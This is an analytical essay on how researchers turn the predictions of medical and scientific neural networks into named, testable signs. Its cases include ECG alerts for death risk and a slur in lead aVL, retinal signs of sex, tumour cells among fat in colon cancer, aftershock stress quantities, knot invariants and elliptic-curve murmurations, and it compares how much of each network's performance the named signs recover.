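The Taiwanese trial of alerts about the risk of death is the strongest evidence for this view. Topol's *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving* notes that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published before it had made preventing deaths its main goal. The death rate was 0.7 percentage points lower with the alerts, or one fewer death for roughly every 140 patients.

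The doctors received a message that the ECG indicated a high risk of death, with a request to "intensively attend to the patient’s conditions". The message, reproduced in The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*, named neither a disease nor a sign in the trace.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The rate of death fell by 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 30%. The fall was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, as expected if the alerts were responsible. Their rate of death was 31% lower. Cardiac deaths in that group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but this very large effect is based on few deaths. Several members of the team declared that they benefit financially from the system.

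Nobody knows exactly how the alerts prevented deaths. High-risk patients received more intensive care when their doctors saw the alerts. The network may have detected danger that the doctors had missed, or the alerts may have made doctors look again at patients they already knew were very ill. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare the network's alerts with alerts from a simple rule based on, say, age and blood pressure. If the simple rule saved as many lives, the unnamed signal would not have been necessary.

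A British trial called TRICORDER shows how a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. The trial tested a stethoscope that records heart sounds and an ECG, and uses AI to look for heart failure and other conditions. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that 96 primary care practices received the device and 109 did not. Practices with the device detected heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so there was no sign of a benefit.

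Doctors in those 96 practices recorded only 12,725 examinations with the stethoscope in a year, or one for every 55 registered patients. National Health Executive's *AI enabled stethoscope helps detect serious heart conditions faster* says the device helped when doctors used it consistently and correctly. But doctors may have used it when they already suspected heart disease, which would make it look more useful than it was.

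### What regulators have allowed

Regulators have cleared some models of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has cleared a network from Bunkerhill Health that detects an ejection fraction of 40% or less from an ordinary ECG (Hodson, 2026, *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*). Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays hospitals about $136 each time they use such a model.

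The FDA authorised Paige Prostate in 2021 to point out areas on prostate biopsy slides that may contain cancer. A pathologist can check its suggestions by looking at the same areas. In 2025 the agency authorised ArteraAI Prostate, which uses biopsy slides to estimate the long-term outlook for men whose prostate cancer has not spread. No pathologist can confirm that estimate by looking at the slides, so doctors must rely on how well earlier predictions matched what happened to patients. In Europe, Owkin has sold MSIntuit CRC since 2022 as a first screen for microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer, with other tests to confirm the result.

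### Failures that nobody can foresee

Doctors who know that a model relies on the height of the T wave can work out which drugs or illnesses might make its predictions wrong. If they know only its AUC, they have to wait for it to make mistakes. In *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence*, Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022) describe a network for detecting weak hearts from ECGs whose performance dropped unexpectedly on outside data.

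Supporters reply that hospitals should test a model locally before using it and keep checking it afterwards. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies from place to place, citing Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments and was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Local testing would catch large failures, but it is expensive and easily misses rare ones. Suppose EAGLE's network had failed completely on a type of patient who makes up one in 1,000 of the population. The group whose doctors saw its predictions would have included only about 12 such patients, too few for anyone to notice the failure.

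One well-known network predicted which patients with pneumonia would die, and it rated those with asthma as being at lower risk than average. This was correct because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. People could recognise the problem because asthma was a named entry in the medical records. If the network had detected the same patients from an unnamed pattern in an X-ray, people might never have noticed it.

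Supporters of tested accuracy argue instead that the network in this case predicted which patients would die under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home. A trial that sent low-scoring patients home might well have exposed the danger, but only by harming some of them.

### Teaching, treatment and theory

Even after a perfect trial result, a doctor without the software could not look for the sign, whereas novices could look for the sign in chicks after reading about it for a minute. Researchers also would not learn from the result what causes the sign or how it fits with what they know about the heart.

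How much a missing name matters to patients depends on what happens after the prediction. In EAGLE, doctors could follow an unexplained warning with an echocardiogram and reach a diagnosis they knew how to treat, so patients lost little from the sign having no name. The Taiwanese alerts about the risk of death had no such confirming test, so doctors had to work out what was wrong, and anyone who wanted to develop a treatment from the result would not know where to start.

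Supporters reply that naming a feature doesn't supply a treatment either. One model of hospital records associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. That finding is easy to understand, but doctors can't tell from it what to change. Once a feature has a name, researchers can ask whether it is a cause, but they still need experiments to find out.

Naming the feature behind a warning might also make doctors more willing to act on it. Some philosophers argue that a less accurate model could help patients more if doctors understood it better. About half of the flagged patients in EAGLE did not get an echocardiogram, even though their doctors had seen the warning. A trial could test this by giving some doctors the warning alone and others the warning with a reason.

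### Whether a readable model would do as well

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a model people can understand often predicts about as well as one they can't. Durán and Jongsma report that she would keep black boxes out of sensitive fields such as medicine altogether, but object that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI.

Whether the evidence supports Rudin depends on the task. For weak hearts, Hughes and colleagues' results largely do, since their decision trees nearly matched the network at Stanford and held up better elsewhere. However, nobody could read through the thousands of cutoffs in those trees, and the formula with only five measurements was less accurate. For atrial fibrillation in normal-looking traces and for sex in the retina, simple models have so far fallen well short of the best networks. Rudin's argument is strongest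 for tasks where people have already named and measured most of the features that matter.

A trial could settle the question for a particular task. In screening for weak hearts, for example, researchers could randomly assign clinics to receive alerts from either the network or the five-measurement formula, then compare how many cases each group found for the same number of scans.

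## Three attempts followed from the network to a named sign

Three teams have come close to tracing an unexplained predictor to a sign that people can look for. One worked with retinal photographs, one with electrocardiograms and one with slides of colon cancer. Each team trained a network, formed a hypothesis about what the network was using, and tested it on patients' data. In the retinal and colon cancer work, doctors then tried to use the sign by eye.

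### Sex in the retina

Delavari and colleagues built a simple network because it would be easier to interpret. They started with a standard network already trained to recognise everyday photographs, then trained it further on part of a set of 4,746 retinal photographs. About two-thirds of the set came from a public collection and the rest from Vancouver General Hospital. They excluded diseased eyes in case some disease was more common in one sex. They also flipped the photographs of right eyes to look like left eyes, to remove a large difference unrelated to sex.

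On photographs not used in training, the network reached an AUC of 0.728 for the Vancouver patients and 0.658 for the public collection. An identical network trained on the same photographs with shuffled sex labels did no better than chance on either set.

To get ideas about what the network used, the team made two kinds of picture. The first was a heat map made with Guided Grad-CAM, a method whose maps had barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers. For the second, a program altered a photograph step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". Thick tubes like blood vessels appeared only in the versions pushed towards male. The optic disc stood out more sharply in those versions and faded in the ones pushed towards female.

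The team used these pictures only as a source of ideas. The pictures gave them the impression that men have more prominent vessels and a more prominent disc, and they turned this into 14 hypotheses that a computer could check by measurement. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and reported that nine held up. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five held up again. The table gives the difference between the male and female averages in standard deviations.

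| Measurement | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Points where vessels fork or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper quadrant on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
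| Size of the vessel-free zone around the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 (reversed) | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower quadrant on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 (reversed) | No |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

A tenth measurement, vessel coverage of the macula, also passed the usual threshold on the 100 photographs, but it is missing from the published results for the 400.

Every difference shrank on the larger set. Some shrinkage is normal, because only differences that look large can pass the test in a small sample, and chance exaggerates some of them. But the fall from 1.07 to 0.27 is more than three times the combined sampling error, so the two sets probably also differed in some other way, even though both came from the same hospital. If the team had stopped at 100 photographs, they could have reported that the number of vessel branches alone predicts sex with an AUC of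 about 0.78, but the same count would give about 0.58 on the 400 photographs.

Some of the five confirmed differences are less secure than others. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That choice is defensible because each hypothesis specified a direction, but with two-sided tests, only the differences in the branches, the forks and the brightness around the disc would have passed.

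### Teaching the retinal signs

The 15 minutes of training began with a short illustrated presentation of the signs, such as a brighter area around the disc in women. People then practised on 50 pairs of photographs and learned the right answer after each one. During practice, the ophthalmologists scored 74.3% and the novices 80.2%. In the final test of 100 pairs, without feedback, both groups scored about 66%.

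Delavari and colleagues point out that this is about as good as their network. That is consistent with people having learned everything the team had extracted from it, but it is weak evidence, because people and the network could be right for different reasons. Practice may also account for part of the improvement. Raat and colleagues' volunteers learned to detect abnormal mammograms from feedback alone, and this experiment had no group that practised without first hearing about the signs. People even did slightly better than the five measured differences should allow, which is an AUC of at most 0.65 according to the weak-cue calculation.

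The list of signs also depends on what the team happened to notice in the pictures. Other groups had found evidence of sex differences in the macula, but Delavari and colleagues did not identify such differences as a theme in their pictures.

In 2025 the same group tried the approach on people with diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the vessels of the retina. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* used 2,967 photographs, selected so that the sexes matched in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. A network first trained on everyday photographs reached an AUC of 0.72, and one first trained to tell the sex of healthy eyes reached 0.75. The heat maps highlighted different areas in men and women, so the group suggested that women may be more prone to swelling of the macula, and men to the advanced form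 of the disease, in which new vessels grow.

The second attempt ended with a hypothesis, and the group did not measure anything in the highlighted areas or test a sign on new photographs. The photographs also can't show whether men get the advanced form more often, because matching the sexes for severity largely removes any such difference.

### A slur in the electrocardiogram

Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the rhythms that cause it, but doctors have trouble telling who needs one. They rely mainly on the ejection fraction, and many people who die suddenly had a normal one or never had it measured.

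In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (2026), Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, including Mullainathan, who also worked on the mug shot study, looked for a better sign. They trained an ordinary 64-layer network to predict sudden cardiac death within a year, using more than 440,000 ECGs from one region of Sweden, linked to death certificates.

According to the *Peer Review File* published with the article, the team guarded against fooling themselves by training the network on 30% of the patients, developing their analysis on another 30%, and leaving the remaining 40% untouched. They promised the journal that, if the article went ahead, they would retrain the network in the same way on the first 60% and freeze it before looking at the rest.

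The AUC was 0.837 in the draft the reviewers saw. Patient Care's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the final result as 0.872, on 119,541 ECGs from the locked portion of the data. If the draft score had come from repeated tinkering, the network would probably have done worse on this untouched data.

The network also worked abroad, where it was tested on different outcomes. In a large American health system, it predicted dangerous heart rhythms with an AUC of 0.822. In Taiwan, it distinguished people who later had a cardiac arrest caused by such a rhythm from a comparison group, with an AUC of 0.767. In the draft, the AUC was only 0.585 for arrests with other causes, so the network was not simply detecting people who were very ill.

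In the final Swedish test, 7.0% of the 2.2% of patients the network ranked as highest risk died suddenly within a year, compared with 4.6% of patients with a low ejection fraction. Only 13.9% of the network's high-risk group had a known low ejection fraction, partly because most people had never had it measured. But the network also identified a group with normal measurements whose yearly rate of sudden death was 6.4%.

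### From the score to the slur

To see what the network was using, the team built a second one that generates realistic heartbeats. According to the podcast Code & Cure, it is a variational autoencoder, the kind of network behind FactorECG. Starting from a real low-risk ECG, the team used this second network to change the heartbeat in small steps, each raising the first network's estimate of risk. Viewed in sequence, the steps show a safe-looking heartbeat turning into a dangerous-looking one.

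Cardiologists already knew many of the features that changed. The new one was at the end of the QRS complex. The trace normally rises to a sharp peak, the R wave, and then drops steeply, often dipping below the baseline to form the S wave. In the high-risk versions, the drop was slurred, meaning slower and less defined, and the S wave disappeared. The change was easiest to see in aVL, the lead that shows the heart's activity from the direction of the left shoulder.

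The team then turned the slur into two numbers that a computer can calculate from any ECG. The first difference is the change in voltage from one reading to the next, which measures how steep the trace is. The second difference is the change in the first difference from one reading to the next, which measures how sharply the trace bends. A slurred stroke has low values of both.

One reviewer found it "striking and almost startling" that a single lead mattered so much, and asked how well each lead predicted on its own. The team calculated the two numbers in every lead and trained 12 new networks, each on one lead. These figures are from the draft and are based on ECGs where the average rate of sudden death within a year was 0.5%.

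| Predictor | AUC | Rate of sudden death in the riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Network on all 12 leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |
| Network on one lead (range) | 0.78–0.82 | 2.1%–4.7% |
| Network on aVL alone | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Steepness in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Bend in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| Bend in lead III (best AUC of any lead) | 0.63 | 1.2% |

Either number in aVL achieves about 24% of the full network's above-chance performance, and the best number in any lead achieves 39%. The gap is wider for the patients at highest risk. The group ranked riskiest by the bend in aVL died suddenly at about three times the average rate, compared with nearly 12 times for the group ranked riskiest by the network. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe the two numbers as a simple stand-in for what the generated heartbeats show, which is itself only part of what the network uses. They value the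 numbers mainly as a source of hypotheses about the heart.

The team was surprised that most other single leads predicted sudden death about as well as aVL, where people had noticed the slur. The team suggests that the cause is a process spread throughout the heart muscle. Alternatively, a local problem could show up in many leads, because they all record the same heartbeats from different directions and may largely repeat each other.

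### Is the slur new, and what causes it?

Another reviewer pointed out that a missing S wave in aVL often accompanies left axis deviation, in which the heart's overall electrical direction tilts to the left. Cardiologists have long recognised this tilt, and one common cause is a block in a branch that carries the signal through the left ventricle. If the slur merely reflected the tilt, the team would have used the network to rediscover a known sign.

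The team replied with a regression that included the tilt, the heart rate and the standard durations. A fall of one standard deviation in the steepness of the trace in aVL was associated with a rise of 0.10 percentage points in the yearly risk of sudden death. The figure for the tilt was 0.08 points, so steepness does add information, about as much as the tilt does. Once the regression included the tilt, the bend in aVL did not clearly add information about sudden death. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, likewise describes the slur as an independent predictor.

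The proposed cause is fibrosis, or scarring, which could break up the electrical signal as it crosses the heart muscle. Scientific American reports that MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed faint, widespread scarring. Obermeyer calls the link preliminary because nobody has confirmed it with tissue samples. The team also labeled the idea as speculative at a reviewer's request.

Sumeet Chugh, who directs a cardiac arrest prevention centre in Los Angeles and was not involved in the study, told the magazine that doctors need much more research before using such findings to choose who gets a defibrillator. High-risk patients who already had a defibrillator died suddenly 54.4% less often than expected, but this comparison was not a randomised trial. Changxin Lai, an engineer who reviewed the article and wrote a commentary on it, is more enthusiastic about the method and says the team extracted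 new knowledge from an AI model.

The slur has not been tested in the way the retinal signs have. The review file describes no experiment in which cardiologists looked for it by eye in unfamiliar ECGs. When the team replied to the reviewers, it had not released the network because of uncertainty about European privacy law. Anyone with ECGs and death records can still check the slur without the network, by calculating the steepness of the trace and seeing whether it predicts who dies.

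### Tumour cells among fat

After surgeons remove a colorectal tumour that has grown through the bowel wall or reached nearby lymph nodes, doctors decide how much chemotherapy to give based partly on the risk that the cancer will kill the patient. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate that risk from stained slides, using 3,652 cases from Graz, Austria. They tested it on 1,239 other cases from the same years, 1984 to 2007, and on 738 cases from 2008 to 2013.

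The network predicted death from the cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.698 in the older cases and 0.686 in the newer ones. These scores are low compared with those for sex or weak hearts, but adding the network to a model based on nine standard facts, such as how deep the tumour had grown, raised that model's AUC from 0.678 to 0.733 in the older cases and from 0.683 to 0.721 in the newer ones.

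The team looked for named features by sorting small patches of the tissue slides into groups. A separate network, built to judge how similar two images look, turned each patch into a list of numbers. A program then divided the patches into 200 groups with similar lists and calculated how much of each patient's tumour belonged to each group. Together, these 200 amounts explained 73% of the variation in the survival network's scores in the older cases and 80% in the newer ones. Ten selected groups explained 57% and 61%. The nine standard facts explained only 18%.

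Three pathologists described what they saw in the ten groups. Most groups showed familiar features, such as small clusters of abnormal-looking cells, which raised the network's score, and tumour that still formed glands, which lowered it. The network scored one group of blurred patches as low-risk, but those patches also showed well-formed glands, so the blur itself may not matter. That group made no clear contribution in the newer cases.

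Another group of patches showed small clusters of poorly differentiated tumour cells next to fat, which the team called the tumour adipose feature. The survival network gave these patches an average score of 2.76, and no other group averaged more than 0.97. Patches in which the tumour had invaded lymph or blood vessels, an established bad sign, averaged 1.03.

Tumour next to fat could simply mean that the cancer had grown deep, since there is a lot of fat outside the bowel's muscular wall, and pathologists already record depth. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore looked only at tumours in the same depth category, and the feature still predicted survival.

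The amount of this feature in a tumour, measured by computer and used as the only predictor, had an AUC of 0.661 in the older cases and 0.682 in the newer ones. Its margin above chance was 81% of the network's in the older cases and 98% in the newer ones. Among the newer patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, the feature scored higher than the network (0.682 against 0.655), though the confidence intervals overlap widely.

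### Pathologists score it by eye

People learned to recognise the feature easily. Wulczyn and colleagues tested five people on 200 patches. The two pathologists identified the feature correctly in 87.0% and 90.5% of cases, and the three non-specialists scored between 90.0% and 95.5%. But recognising the feature in a patch is easier than judging a whole tumour spread over many slides.

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), tried the harder task on new patients. Two pathologists in Monza, Italy, studied example patches and some practice cases, then examined slides from 258 patients under an ordinary microscope without knowing the patients' outcomes. They recorded the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread. On first review they chose the same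 category in 72% of cases and agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread. According to L'Imperio and colleagues, that matches or beats the usual agreement on some signs pathologists already use.

Patients with widespread tumour among fat died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without the feature, after accounting for cancer stage (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Patients who had it in one or several places died no faster than those without it. Patients with widespread involvement died from the cancer itself at 2.29 times the rate of those without the feature, but the confidence interval is wide (1.09 to 4.70) because only 36 patients died from the cancer.

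L'Imperio and colleagues do not report an AUC, but it can be roughly estimated from their counts of deaths. By six years, 16 patients with the widespread feature and 20 without it had died of the cancer, while 23 and 121 were still alive and under observation. Treated as a yes-or-no test, the pathologists' judgment separated these two outcomes with an AUC of about 0.64. The network's AUC in Austria was about 0.69, so the pathologists would have recovered about three-quarters of its above-chance performance. With so few deaths, the true share could be anything from about 30% to more than 100%. The comparison is also indirect, because nobody ran the network on the Italian slides.

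Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes this as, to the company's knowledge, the first demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The feature was not entirely new, though, because other pathologists had independently described places at the edge of a tumour where cancer cells touch fat with no connective tissue in between, which they named SARIFA. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the two features and finds striking similarities.

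This overlap makes the sign more believable, because two very different methods led to it, and suggests that pathologists did not need a network to find it. Later evidence supports the link with survival, but *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, which pools the studies of contact between tumour and fat, notes that all of them were retrospective. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* covers more than 4,000 patients from four international groups. Poorly differentiated tumours and tumours that touched fat were both more common among those that deep learning had rated high-risk.

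### Comparing the shares recovered

| Named sign | Who or what measured it | AUC of the sign | AUC of the network | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal signs of sex | Trained ophthalmologists | 0.66 | 0.73 (the team's own) | 70% |
| Retinal signs of sex | Trained ophthalmologists | 0.66 | 0.97 (Google's) | 34% |
| Slur in lead aVL | Computer | 0.58 | 0.84 | 24% |
| Tumour among fat, older cases | Computer | 0.66 | 0.70 | 81% |
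| Tumour among fat, newer cases | Computer | 0.68 | 0.69 | 98% |
| Tumour among fat, Italian cases | Pathologists | about 0.64 | about 0.69 (Austrian cases) | about 75% |

The shares run from 24% to 98%, but the signs are much closer in strength, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68. Most of the spread comes from differences in the networks' performance. Survival after colon cancer is hard to predict from a slide, so the network isn't far above chance and one moderately good sign nearly matches it. If that network had reached an AUC of 0.87, as the final one for sudden cardiac death did, the same sign, tumour among fat, would have recovered less than half of the network's performance.

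The scores also differ in scope, since the retinal score reflects several signs, which people judged by eye after 50 practice pairs, while the ECG score comes from a single number that the team chose for its simplicity. A better measure of the slur, or one that combined several leads, might recover more.

Recovering a high share of the network's performance also doesn't mean that people understand most of what it does. In the colon study, one feature recovered at least 81% of the network's performance, but ten features together explained only about 60% of the variation in its scores. Both can be true because some of that variation doesn't help predict who dies. But some may come from real signs that overlap with tumour among fat, and we couldn't detect them from the share recovered.

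For a fairer comparison, each team would have to measure its sign both by computer and by eye, on the same cases used to test the best available network. Much of this would take little extra work in the retinal study, because the computer has already measured all five differences in the 400 photographs. The team could combine those measurements into a single score and compare its AUC with those of the ophthalmologists and a stronger network on the same eyes.

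## How often extraction succeeds across the sciences

Nobody seems to have counted how often extraction succeeds. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Rule of Thumb*. They searched a research database for articles that combined a term such as "explainable artificial intelligence" with the name of a science, and found 1,151. A language model picked out 111 whose abstracts seemed to describe forming new hypotheses. The team checked those by hand and kept 56, or 4.9% of the total.

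That figure is a lower bound, because nobody checked the 1,040 articles that the language model rejected. If the model was wrong about those as often as it was about the 111, the true share would be about 49%. The count also covers only attempts, since Rawal and colleagues didn't record how many of the hypotheses turned out to be right. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, a 2023 review, calls validating such discoveries a "grand challenge".

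Without a proper count, the best alternative is to grade individual cases by how far people got.

| Grade | What people have achieved |
|---|---|
| Location | They know which part of the input matters, but not what in it matters |
| Confounder | They have shown that the model relies on something other than the phenomenon of interest |
| Candidate | They have described a feature but not tested it on new cases |
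| Confirmed | The feature predicts the outcome in cases that played no part in finding it |
| Usable | A person can recognise the feature without a computer, and it still predicts the outcome |
| Theory or proof | They can explain why the feature predicts the outcome, or have proved that it must |

The grade is separate from the share of a model's performance recovered, so a feature that doctors recognise easily may still account for little of that performance. Some of the cases where extraction went furthest come from outside medicine.

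### Earthquake aftershocks

A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and aftershocks follow in some places but not others. In 2018, DeVries and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks would occur. Its inputs for each block of ground were the absolute values of six components of the stress change and the negatives of those values. The network's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress, the traditional measure.

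The team then found an almost complete description of what the network had learned. Three known stress quantities each explain more than 98% of the variation in its predictions, according to the abstract reproduced in Harvard FAS Research Computing's *deep learning of aftershock patterns*. One of them is the sum of the sizes of the six components.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, showed that nobody had needed the network. They put one of these quantities into a formula with two adjustable numbers and got the same AUC of 0.85, whereas the network had 13,451 adjustable numbers. Members of DeVries's team had themselves published AUCs of about 0.85 for the same quantities in 2017. Mignan and Broccardo did slightly better, at 0.86, with a formula that doesn't use stress at all:

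score = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

r is the distance in metres from the part of the fault that broke, and d is the fault's average slip in metres. The score drops to 0.5 about 24 kilometres away if the fault slipped one metre, and at twice that distance if it slipped four. None of these models is precise. Only 5.4% of the blocks that scored above 0.5 had aftershocks.

Simple models still perform well in earthquake forecasting. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) reports that a neural network no longer outperformed a linear model once the linear model had a separate constant for each area.

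### Knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same when someone bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered link between the algebraic and geometric invariants.

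In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis describes how a team trained a network on 2.7 million knots to predict a knot's signature from about 12 geometric invariants. The network was right 78% of the time. The team then used the calculation behind a common type of heat map to find which inputs mattered most. Three stood out, and a network trained on those three alone did almost as well.

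The three numbers describe a parallelogram, which one gets by cutting open and flattening a tube around the knot. One side is a length, λ, and the other is a complex number, μ. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, which measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles:

slope = λ × (real part of μ) / |μ|²

A knot's signature is roughly half its slope. For example, one knot has a slope of −18.6, half of which is −9.3, and a signature of −8. A formula using only the slope predicts the signature with 78% accuracy, which matches the network's performance.

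The team's first conjecture was that the gap between the slope and twice the signature could never exceed a certain limit, which depended only on the volume of the space around the knot. Several large collections of knots supported this. But the mathematicians then constructed knots that broke the rule. They added another geometric quantity, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space has a very narrow part. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, proved the new version:

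|2 × signature − slope| < c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

where c is the same number for every knot of the kind they studied. The first conjecture would have earned the grade "confirmed", since it held in several sets of new data, and yet it was false as a general rule. A medical team can rarely construct the patient who would break its rule.

Davis thinks the network's part in this was small. It contributed to two of eleven steps. Ordinary statistics would probably have been enough, since there were only 12 inputs and the relationship was simple.

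Davis is more impressed by the team's second result, which concerns a 40-year-old conjecture about symmetry. The conjecture is that a certain short polynomial can be calculated from a certain graph, a set of points joined by links. Some of the graphs have 362,880 points, too many for anyone to understand intuitively. A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients with 63% to 98% accuracy, and with at least 95.6% when the team gave it only part of each graph. One type of link mattered to the predictions more often than the mathematicians expected. This led them to a way of splitting the graph in two, and they proved that a formula based on one such split gives the polynomial. In 2021 they had not yet proved that every split of this type works, a result that would settle the conjecture.

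### Elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, such as y² + y = x³ − x. Its rank is 0 if only finitely many of the solutions are whole numbers or fractions, and higher if infinitely many are. Mathematicians also count the solutions when only remainders after division by a prime p matter, and write aₚ for p minus this count. The equation above has 16 such solutions for p = 11, so a₁₁ is −5.

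*Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier that predicts a curve's rank from a list of these numbers. It distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with 96.1% precision. To find out how the ranks differed, the team averaged aₚ over many curves with similar ranks and similar conductors, a measure of a curve's complexity.

The averages of aₚ swing above and below zero as p grows, although mathematicians expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions and so lower values of aₚ. Among 190 groups of curves with odd rank and conductors between 200 and 400, the average is −2.26 at p = 13, 1.51 at p = 53 and −1.79 at p = 97. For curves with larger conductors, the swings stretch in proportion but keep the same shape. The team called these swings murmurations.

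Murmurations are a real discovery, but they probably explain little of how classifiers predict the rank of an elliptic curve. When researchers examined neural networks trained on the same kind of data, the signals they found came mostly from Mestre–Nagao sums, which mathematicians already knew were related to rank. Yang-Hui He and colleagues also say that the key step in discovering murmurations was a human choice about how to represent and average the data. Experts told them that people could have spotted the pattern in data from the 1950s.

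Mathematicians have since proved that murmurations occur in several related families of objects, which Cowan lists in *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024). For elliptic curves, the proof is only partial. In *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025), Sawin and Sutherland sorted the curves by the size of their coefficients, because almost no statistical results exist for curves sorted by conductor. In *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026), Kumar describes their formula as the only one for elliptic curves that doesn't depend on unproved assumptions. But it averages over numbers with no small prime factors, rather than over primes. Kumar proved that a simpler version still holds when the average covers a much narrower range of numbers.

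### Case notes, games and inflation

Economists have begun to do the same with text. *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) describes a study of child protection investigators in Michigan, who decide whether to open a case against a family (Baron and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 36% of the investigators made better decisions than an algorithm that used only the standard data fields. To find out what else mattered, the economists trained a model to predict the decision from the investigators' written notes. Then, among families with similar risk on the standard data, they compared notes that the model scored high with notes that it scored low.

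A language model named five themes in the contrasting notes, such as corroborated injuries and evidence of adequate care. On new cases, the themes recovered about 84% of the model's above-chance AUC. Better investigators were also more likely to record evidence in the family's favour. But the investigators who wrote the notes also made the decisions, so some themes may reflect how they justify a decision rather than what led them to it.

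Dell and Rambachan also measured how much information is lost when features are named. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in 2,951 survey answers about the causes of inflation, and a language model to name them. The features raised the share of variation explained in people's inflation forecasts from 10.8% to 16.7%. The named concepts raised it to only 14.7%, so about a third of the gain was lost.

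In an older example, Liang and Fudenberg looked at simple games in which an algorithm predicted people's choices correctly and a standard theory did not. They noticed that the players were avoiding risk. Adding risk aversion to the theory made it predict as well as the algorithm, and it continued to do well on new data.

### The cases side by side

The model scores are AUCs unless the table says otherwise.

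| Prediction | Model's score | What people named | Grade | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, retina | 0.73; 0.97 (Google) | Vessels, brightness around the disc | Usable | 70%; 34% |
| Sex, retina with diabetic damage | 0.75 | Different areas in men and women | Location | – |
| Heart attacks and similar events, retina | 0.70 | Age | Candidate | 80% |
| Low haemoglobin, front of the eye | 0.79 | Eyeliner | Confounder | – |
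| High blood sugar, front of the eye | 0.70 | Paler eyelid edge | Candidate | – |
| Weak heart, ECG | 0.94 | Five standard measurements | Confirmed | 82% |
| Atrial fibrillation, normal ECG | 0.87 | Nothing | None | – |
| Sudden death, ECG | 0.84 | Slur in one lead | Confirmed | 24% |
| EGFR mutation, lung cancer slides | 0.89 | Nothing specific | Location | – |
| BRAF mutation, colorectal cancer slides | 0.78 | Look of microsatellite instability | Confounder | – |
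| Death from colorectal cancer, slides | 0.69–0.70 | Tumour among fat | Usable | 75%–98% |
| Hip fracture, X-ray | 0.78 | Scanner, priority and other records | Confounder | Over 100% |
| Race, X-ray | 0.91–0.98 | Nothing | None | – |
| Judge's decision, mug shot | 0.63 | Grooming, heavy face | Confirmed | 42% |
| Opening a child protection case, notes | Not given | Five themes | Confirmed | 84% |
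| Inflation forecasts, survey answers | 16.7% of variation | 20 concepts | Confirmed | 66% of the gain |
| Choices in simple games | Not given | Risk aversion | Confirmed | About 100% |
| Aftershocks, stress changes | 0.85 | Known stress quantities | Confirmed | 100% |
| Knot signature | 78% accuracy | Natural slope | Proof | 100% |
| Polynomials, graphs | At least 95.6% accuracy | A way to split the graph | Proof | – |
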